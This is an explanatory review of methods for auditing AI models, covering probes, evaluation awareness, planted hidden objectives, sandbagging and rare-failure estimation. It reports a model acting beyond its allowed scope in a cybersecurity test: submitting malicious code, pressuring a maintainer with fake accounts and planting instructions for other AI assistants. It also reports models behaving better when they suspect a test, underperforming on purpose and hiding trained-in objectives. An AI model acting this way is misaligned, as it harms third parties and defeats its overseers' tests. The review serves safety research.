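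The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones to vary. The second had the same layout, but the researchers trained it conventionally to copy the first one's output. Both networks produce effectively identical pictures of a skull. In the bred network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, symmetry appears only in the last layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture.

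Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation fractured, because separate parts of the network do the same job for different inputs, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones. This is an extreme form of underspecification, since the two networks give the same output for every input. The copy therefore has no hidden failure to find as long as nobody changes it. The difference would matter in further training, because a correction to the left side of the skull wouldn't automatically carry over to the right.

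The idea that large models are organised like this is a hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three tries, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This hints that the hypothesis might be true, because a model that uses separate mechanisms for different objects can be right about one kind and wrong about another. But six answers are weak evidence about how GPT-3 computed them, and even weaker evidence about current models.

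In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) discuss what can be inferred from a system's behaviour. A system's behaviour is systematic if it can handle new combinations of familiar parts, as when someone who understands "the octopus ate the fish" can also understand "the fish ate the octopus". Its representations are systematic if its internal states are built from reusable parts, such as one representation of "octopus" used in both sentences.

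Success on a test is evidence for systematic representations only if the test can't be passed some other way. For example, psychologists once gave animals a task meant to show that they could recognise sameness, but some animals solved it by responding to how varied the items were. Failure is ambiguous too, because a system may lack the right representation or may have it but not use it properly. The random-walk taxi network seemed to lack a map when judged by its outputs alone. Vegner and colleagues argue that researchers need to examine a system's internals to decide between these explanations.

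### How to tell whether a system uses what it encodes

Control tasks, such as Lovering and colleagues' scrambled Hex boards or Li and colleagues' network with random weights, check whether the probe is computing a property itself instead of reading it from the network. They can't show whether the network uses that property.

That requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the encoded information and predicts how the output should change. The intervention also needs a control, such as a random change of the same size, because any large disturbance can alter an output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used this approach to check which parts of a probe's reading mattered to a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model answered "True" or "False" to factual statements under instructions to deceive, and the probe read whether each statement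 was true.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely each matched the direction the probe reads and, separately, by how strongly small changes to each affected the model's answer. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it.

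Even the features that changed the answers didn't control honesty. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the answers became no more accurate. An intervention can therefore show that a feature affects the output without confirming that its label is correct.

Both checks cover only the inputs tested, so they need repeating on new ones. The taxi network used its position correctly on ordinary rides but lost track of it on long ones, and the chess model trained on human games broke the rules much more often after a random opening. The new inputs should include those an adversary finds, since a reassuring probe result is most likely to be wrong there.

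A researcher could test the chess models by taking the positions where the attack forced an illegal move and strengthening the representation of the correct board in the middle layers. If the model then played a legal move, the network had probably failed to retrieve the board reliably, as the taxi network failed to retrieve its position. If the move stayed illegal even though similar edits changed the model's moves in ordinary games, the network would more likely be misapplying the rules.

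## Can these methods find hidden behaviour in language models?

The tests described so far rely on a system treating a test input as it would treat the same input in use. A Go program can't tell whether its opponent is a researcher, but a language model can often tell when it is being tested, because the text may contain clues such as an implausible company name or a temptation that appears too conveniently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, testers can ask the right question, get a good answer and still draw the wrong conclusion about its behaviour in use.

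Let a be the share of test runs in which the model treats the situation as a test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and r₀ its rate in the others. The tester measures

r = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀,

but the rate in ordinary use is probably closer to r₀. Since r₁ can't be below zero, r₀ is at most r/(1 − a). If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs and suspects a test in 20% of them, r₀ is at most 1.25%. If it suspects a test in 95% of them, r₀ could be as high as 20%.

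Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use and asked them which came from tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. These results don't show how often a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody asks.

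### Suspicion that a model doesn't write down

A developer can count how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The 2025 system card for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, reports such remarks in about 13% of transcripts from automated tests. But a model may react to the signs of a test without writing about them, so the count can be too low.

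Developers therefore also look for suspicion in the activations. One method is to run the model on pairs of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and average the difference between their activations in some layer. This gives a direction v. In later runs, the researcher replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change, and compares how often the model misbehaves with and without it. If misbehaviour rises, some of the earlier good behaviour may have depended on the suspicion.

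Anthropic's researchers tried a version of this on Sonnet 4.5. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that had become more active on alignment tests as training progressed, and some of these responded to fake or suspicious content. Suppressing such features made the model misbehave more in some tests, though generally no more than earlier Claude models.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a model whose behaviour outside tests they knew. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* describes how they trained the model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during tests but not in ordinary use. They calculated the steering direction from the model as it was before this training, so the direction couldn't simply encode the planted habit. Steering made the model write code as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained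 a clear sign of a test.

Anthropic continued this work in 2026 with Claude Mythos. Its researchers looked for unspoken awareness in the activations and tested whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour, as Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and says that the model doesn't always put either into words.

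According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the June card, the model's activations showed signs that it was aware of being graded in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where it had a good opportunity to game its grader. The model almost never mentioned this awareness in writing, so counting written remarks would have missed nearly all of these episodes. The awareness affected how the model presented its work (for example, it hedged more) but not the code itself.

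Experiments that suppress suspicion are hard to interpret. A feature for suspicious content would also help a model detect a fraudulent email, so a model without it may misbehave because it has become worse at recognising deception. Switching off the pawn feature in Leela Chess Zero raised a similar problem. A researcher could compare the result of suppressing suspicion with that of a random change of the same size, and also check whether the altered model still detects ordinary fraud.

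### When a model's judgement and its actions disagree

After an incident in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had reason to compare what a model says about an action with whether it takes that action. AISI had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, in a test with internet access and with Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

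In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with planted instructions. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. They stopped the run just before the model submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, the system replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, and the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating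 that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true attack rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

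Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the models' answers and actions clearly disagreed in just three cases, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The question and the task are both output tests. A developer who relied on the question would have concluded that Mythos 5 could tell when an attack was wrong and would therefore refrain. This resembles the chess networks whose activations encoded the right board while their moves broke the rules, except that Mythos 5's own answer contains the information, so finding it doesn't require a probe.

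Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engages in motivated reasoning, reaching conclusions that let it continue its task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. There is only indirect evidence that training to complete tasks caused this, because AISI had no detailed information about the training.

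The researchers next ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to such a target, and the main reason stated in its chain of thought when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
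| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both score 0% in the broader test, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack seemed too difficult. It had also attacked frequently in the replays of the original incident, where most of the work was already done. Its score is therefore weak evidence of what it would do when an attack is easy.

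Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. If it mentioned its suspicion whenever it had any, r₀ is at most 0.60/0.98, or about 61%, so suspicion can hardly have affected the result. When asked afterwards what the test was for, it said alignment 45% of the time, but the question may have prompted the idea. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

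A model's suspicion that its surroundings are simulated can instead inflate the results, because the model may attack in the belief, correct in these experiments, that nobody will be harmed. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. AISI nevertheless advises evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence. Mythos 5's targets in the July incident were real, although it also described them as simulated.

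All of these measurements rely on the models' written reasoning and answers. A more direct test would be to suppress suspicion in the newer models' activations and repeat the 100 challenges, provided the intervention passed the checks for gullibility and general disturbance.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

Investigators can't be sure what there is to find in an ordinary model, so researchers test how well audits work by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known audit of this kind.

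The researchers planted an objective concerning reward models, which automatically score a language model's answers during training. They first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then rewarded the language model for exploiting some of these biases and trained it not to reveal what it was doing. It also exploited biases left out of this second stage, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, along with a list of habits.

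Four teams had three days to investigate the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

One successful approach used sparse autoencoders. Investigators identified the features that were active when the model did something odd, then looked up the training documents that activated the same features. These documents were about the biases of reward models. Investigators could also search the training data directly for odd habits they had noticed in conversation. After finding a few of the invented documents, they could work out the rest of the hidden behaviour fairly easily.

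The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, which the fourth did not. The data may have mattered more, because the planted documents practically stated the answer, so the result may be weaker support for examining activations than it is often taken to be. Later in the study, when the researchers already knew the objective, they exposed it without the weights or the data by having the model continue a conversation as the user instead of the assistant. Training had taught the model not to reveal the biases as the assistant, but it still revealed them when writing the user's side. The study had only four teams and one planted objective, so it shows that an audit can succeed but not how often audits would.

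### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons possible on a larger scale with *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Some, like flattery, appear in many ordinary conversations, while others, like a secret loyalty to a country, appear only in particular contexts.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some copies of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in the model. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method taught the model to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The other also penalised confessions, and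 it worked better. Combining fourteen behaviours with two methods of planting and two of concealment produced 56 models.

The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under investigation and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A separate model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

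Several tools change the form of the conversation. In prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, as in the study of reward-model biases. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no conversation around it. "With a helper" in the table means another language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool and returned all the results.

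| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools therefore succeeded because the helper wrote a wide range of prompts. As with KataGo, the difficulty was finding the right input.

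Tools that used the activations did less well. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same training against confession, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On models with the stronger training against confession, tools that had helped with easier models often made the investigator worse. The most useful were activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, and a form of steering that pushed the model towards confessing. Each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

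Sparse autoencoders may have given disappointing results partly because the tool showed features from only 50 general prompts. A feature tied to a secret loyalty might become active only when the conversation turns to a particular country, so those prompts could have missed it. A more selective search might have done better, such as the successful human teams' approach of starting from something odd.

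The investigator also made poor use of good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced output that pointed to the right behaviour when examined separately, but didn't raise the investigator's success rate. The investigator sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't separate useful results from noise, or saw the evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the tools might rank differently if a stronger model or a person used them.

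Different tools also helped the investigator find different behaviours. Petri's transcripts lowered its overall success rate, but it identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with them, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a planted concern with animal welfare, the number fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with the transcripts. Petri had used its standard scenarios, many of which give a model the chance to commit sabotage, so its transcripts covered some behaviours much better than others.

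The success rates make all the tools look better than they are in one respect. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and checking nine false accusations would take a lot of work.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), another planted-behaviour study, is more favourable to internal methods. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and an opposing team tried to identify the underperforming models. Some models imitated a weaker model so well that output tests couldn't expose them. Methods based on activations were more promising, but the investigators still couldn't reliably tell the underperforming models from the normal ones. Further training on a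 single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it could also improve a normal model, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

### Do sparse autoencoders help in practice?

Sparse autoencoders had produced disappointing results before AuditBench. In March 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The researchers cared most about prompts unlike the training examples, such as jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. If a sparse autoencoder had isolated a general concept of harmful intent, a classifier built on that feature should work well on new disguises.

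A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A classifier that used a single sparse autoencoder feature did much worse, and one that combined about twenty features fitted the familiar examples but did less well on the new ones. Training the autoencoder on more chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

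Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They tested classifiers under difficult conditions, including scarce examples and wrong labels. The autoencoders did better than simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. The researchers also found that simpler methods could expose misleading patterns in the data, which had seemed to be a strength of the autoencoders.

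These experiments mostly test whether sparse autoencoders can detect something a researcher has already defined and labelled, which favours a probe. They don't test whether autoencoders can suggest what to look for, as they did for some of the teams searching for the hidden objective. AuditBench tests that use more closely, and its results were also poor. For now, the evidence favours a probe for monitoring a known property and supports a modest role for sparse autoencoders as a source of ideas. Researchers should compare them with sources that take less effort, such as searching the training data.

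### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

An audit with a known answer is informative only if the planted behaviour is about as hard to find as one that arises by accident. AuditBench gives reason to doubt that it is, because the method of planting had a large effect on success rates. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Given the overall rate of 58.0%, models that had learned from demonstrations must have averaged only about 31%. The behaviours were the same, so the difference comes from the training.

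Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work by Minder and colleagues, who found that simple methods could recover the subject of some models' extra training from the models' activations. Brief training on one topic seems to leave an obvious trace. Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than behaviours that emerge gradually from billions of varied examples, because the latter might leave no such trace and might not be described in any training documents.

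But planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. The researchers trained their models not to confess, whereas a model with an accidental habit, such as flattery, may have no tendency to hide it. Mythos 5's attack on the maintainer was a natural failure and was obvious from the record of the run. Finding it required a situation that triggered it, and it was harder to explain than to notice.

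Planted behaviours are therefore better for comparing tools than for estimating how many natural failures an audit would find. A tool that can't find a planted behaviour, which is known to exist, isn't ready for use on its own. If a tool succeeds, the next step is to try it on natural failures that the investigators don't yet know about, such as those in an older model that its developer now understands.

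### How much access does an auditor need?

Outside auditors often get only black-box access to a model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that this isn't enough. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of finding them by trial and error. The auditor can also disturb the model's activations directly, or train a copy further to see whether an apparently missing ability comes back.

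Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which covers things like the training data, the developer's methods and the results of internal tests. Auditors can use this information to decide where to look. The training data revealed the planted preference for pleasing reward models, and AISI's investigators couldn't establish the cause of Mythos 5's conduct without information about its training.

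AuditBench's best tools used no activations, but they still needed deeper access than many chat products allow. Sheshadri and colleagues call them black-box tools, but an auditor has to control the raw text that the model receives, for example to write the start of the model's answer or ask for the user's next message. By the definitions used for the Go attacks, that is grey-box access. AISI's researchers also needed the models' full chains of thought, which they call crucial to understanding the incident at all. Developers can therefore provide some of the most useful access while giving up much less than the weights.

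Developers have two main objections to giving auditors more access. An auditor with the weights could leak them or have them stolen, and other information could help criminals or competitors. Access also takes staff time, computing power and special software, and AuditBench suggests that tools for reading activations may not yet be useful enough to justify the expense. Casper and colleagues answer the security objection by proposing ways for auditors to use the weights without holding a copy. A developer can run an auditor's programs on its own computers and return only the results, or let auditors work on its premises under legal duties of confidentiality. These arrangements reduce the risk of theft but add to the cost, and the developer still sees what the auditor is testing.

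In October 2026, Anthropic adopted a form of on-site access when it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outsiders should examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

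Five days later, METR published a review that it had prepared under the older, more limited arrangement. The review covers the part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment in high-stakes settings. In that part, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, partly because its alignment tests suggested that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely. Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed, which would weaken the evidence from those tests.

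In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models become more capable, even if alignment test results stay the same.

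Even this limited access changed the reviewers' conclusions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An earlier review by METR (2026) of the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 also drew on unpublished material from Anthropic, along with METR's own measurements of the model.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR says that no conclusion changed during the company's review of the text. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on much deeper access. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it wanted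 to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had removed material and which findings depended on it.

Deeper access can therefore leave the public with less to check. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that auditors have no settled methods to apply, and that nobody can develop them while the evidence stays private. For instance, outsiders can't tell whether a model scores well on an alignment test because it is well behaved or because its training taught it to do well on such tests. An auditor with the training records could investigate, but other researchers could check the answer only if the developer let the auditor publish the evidence.

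## How much does a search that finds nothing prove?

One failure is enough to refute a claim that a system is safe, but a search that finds none is evidence only about the failures it could have reached. For example, a Go program that has beaten a thousand opponents may still lose if the next one tries something that none of the others did.

### Lower and upper bounds

For games, the definition of exploitability makes this asymmetry exact. Let σ be an opponent that somebody has trained against a program π, let v be the payoff to the opponent's side under perfect play, and let M be the largest average payoff the rules allow. Then

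u(σ, π) − v ≤ exploitability(π) ≤ M − v.

The trained opponent appears only on the left side of the inequality. In Go without draws, with each side playing both colours equally often, v is 0.5 and M is 1, so the upper bound is 0.5 and stays there even after a hundred trained opponents have failed. Lowering it would require calculating the best possible response, which, as *Approximate Exploitability* points out, means going through the full game tree.

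The lower bound can depend heavily on which adversary is used. Against the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of attack and defence, the two outside adversaries won so few games at 4,096 visits that the lower bound from their results is zero. The ninth adversary's 59% win rate raises the bound to 0.09.

An upper bound on failures has to come from a method other than search. Statistics can provide one for a stated distribution of inputs, such as a failure rate of at most 3/n after n trials without a failure, and a proof can provide one for every case it covers.

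### Sampling failures on purpose

Even for a known distribution, ordinary sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day, but a tester would need about three million trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence.

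Importance sampling, which Uesato and colleagues used to estimate their humanoid's failure rate, reduces the number of trials by drawing from a distribution in which failures are more common, then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the probability that a system produces the output x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. For any other distribution q that gives every possible failure some probability,

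failure rate = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · h(x).

The second sum is an average over outputs drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it by drawing n outputs from q, adding up the weights p(x)/q(x) of the ones that are failures, and dividing by n.

Suppose a language model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% of its answers open by agreeing to help, and a fifth of those turn out to be harmful. The true failure rate is then 0.02%, and there is an 82% chance that 1,000 ordinary samples contain no failures. Suppose the tester then alters the model so that half its answers open by agreeing, without changing what follows each opening. About 100 of 1,000 answers will now be harmful. To correct for the alteration, each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is about 0.2/1,000, or 0.02%. The standard error is about a tenth of that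 estimate. Ordinary sampling would need more than half a million answers to be as precise.

The method can also miss failures without any warning. Suppose the same model has another kind of harmful answer, which opens with a refusal and then gives the information anyway. If this happens in 0.05% of refusals, the true failure rate is about 0.07%. The altered model refuses only half the time, so there is a 78% chance that 1,000 of its answers contain no failure of this kind. In that case the tester will again report 0.02%, less than a third of the true rate, with the same small standard error. The method is still unbiased when averaged over many runs, because when such a failure does turn up, it counts as about two failures and makes the estimate far too high.

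Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling on real language models. They first showed that checking one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 undisguised harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

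The researchers made harmful answers more common by adding a direction to each model's activations that made it less likely to refuse. They also mixed the altered model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens, because the weights p(x)/q(x) vary less when the model being sampled is closer to the original. Estimates from 1,000 answers sampled this way generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones. However, the comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answer, so it mainly tests the method on failures that happen at least once in about 10,000 answers.

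Some estimates are far lower than that. For one request, the researchers estimated that Phi-4 had a 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer, but a 0.15% chance when the request was reworded without changing its meaning. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner, but it couldn't check an estimate as low as 5 in a trillion. That estimate might be so low only because the altered model rarely produced the kind of harmful answer that the original would give.

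Liu and colleagues estimate the failure rate without altering the model. Their method generates many partial answers at once, pausing at intervals to sort them into groups using the model's activations. It then copies answers in the sparsely filled groups and drops some from the crowded ones, while keeping the total weight of each group the same. Suppose two of 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, look as if they might become harmful. The method could replace those two with 50 copies weighing 0.0004 each, and keep 50 samples of the other 98, weighing 0.0196 each. If five of the 50 copies end in harm and none of the other samples do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

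Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped. If the activations predict poorly which answers will become harmful, the method is less efficient but still right on average. As with importance sampling, the estimate can still be zero in most runs when failures are rare enough.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer may also need to know how risky the worst of a million queries will be, after testing only a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the riskiest queries in the test. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be above zero even if no sampled answer has shown it. They then convert p to a score,

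ψ = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

ψ(n) ≈ c + k · log n,

where c and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

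Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−4. The tenfold increase in n halves the exponent. If the line continues, one query in 10,000 will have a p of at least 10^−2, and one in 100,000 a p of at least 10^−1. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly show no failure, yet a deployment with 100,000 queries should include one that causes the failure about a tenth of the time.

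The researchers tested the forecasts on up to 100,000 generated queries per topic. Some queries asked Claude models for instructions on making dangerous chemical or biological substances. In other tests, they varied a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) and measured how often it answered multiple-choice questions with a misaligned option, such as one that would increase its power. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest scores.

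| Quantity forecast | Error | Error of simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries likely to produce a key harmful word (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful answer (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice, where the test had found none above 50% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
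| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, so these forecasts are more useful for ranking risks than for estimating their size. They are more accurate with more data. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all sizes, the method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A smaller and more realistic test counted any answer containing a key piece of the instructions as a success. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

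Angell and colleagues used their own estimates for a similar forecast. If a share s of queries have a risk above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. With s = 1% and n = 300, that is 95%. Their forecasts matched the results on held-out queries well, but the random split made the test easier. The queries were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so nearly every request had rewordings on both sides.

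All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt, and the deployments they studied were at most a thousand times larger than the test. A forecast also can't include a kind of failure missing from the sample. If a developer applied the method to 1,000 ordinary KataGo games, probably none would contain a large vulnerable loop. The ten riskiest games would reflect other weaknesses, so the line would extrapolate the risk from those weaknesses instead.

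### Estimating from activations instead of outputs

A model's activations might provide information about failures that no sampled input has triggered. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on small language models. They estimated how often a model would rank a particular, very unlikely token first when given random inputs from a precisely specified distribution. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with methods that extrapolate from the activations on ordinary inputs.

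One of the extrapolation methods splits each activation list into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the inputs did. This assumes the two parts vary independently. If the parts that most favour the token only ever occur with remainders that suppress it, the method will predict failures that never happen.

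Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than extrapolating from activations, and that both beat ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark but were less favourable about searching for inputs. The benchmark's reference probabilities range from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and were measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. For the rarest tokens, the input searches often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer couldn't make this adjustment, because it requires the probabilities they are trying to estimate.

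Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into more likely steps. An event with a probability of 10^−8, for example, could be divided into eight steps that each have a probability of a tenth. The method draws samples from a probability distribution fitted to the model's activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, and makes varied copies of them. It repeats the selection and copying until some samples produce the token. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept at each step.

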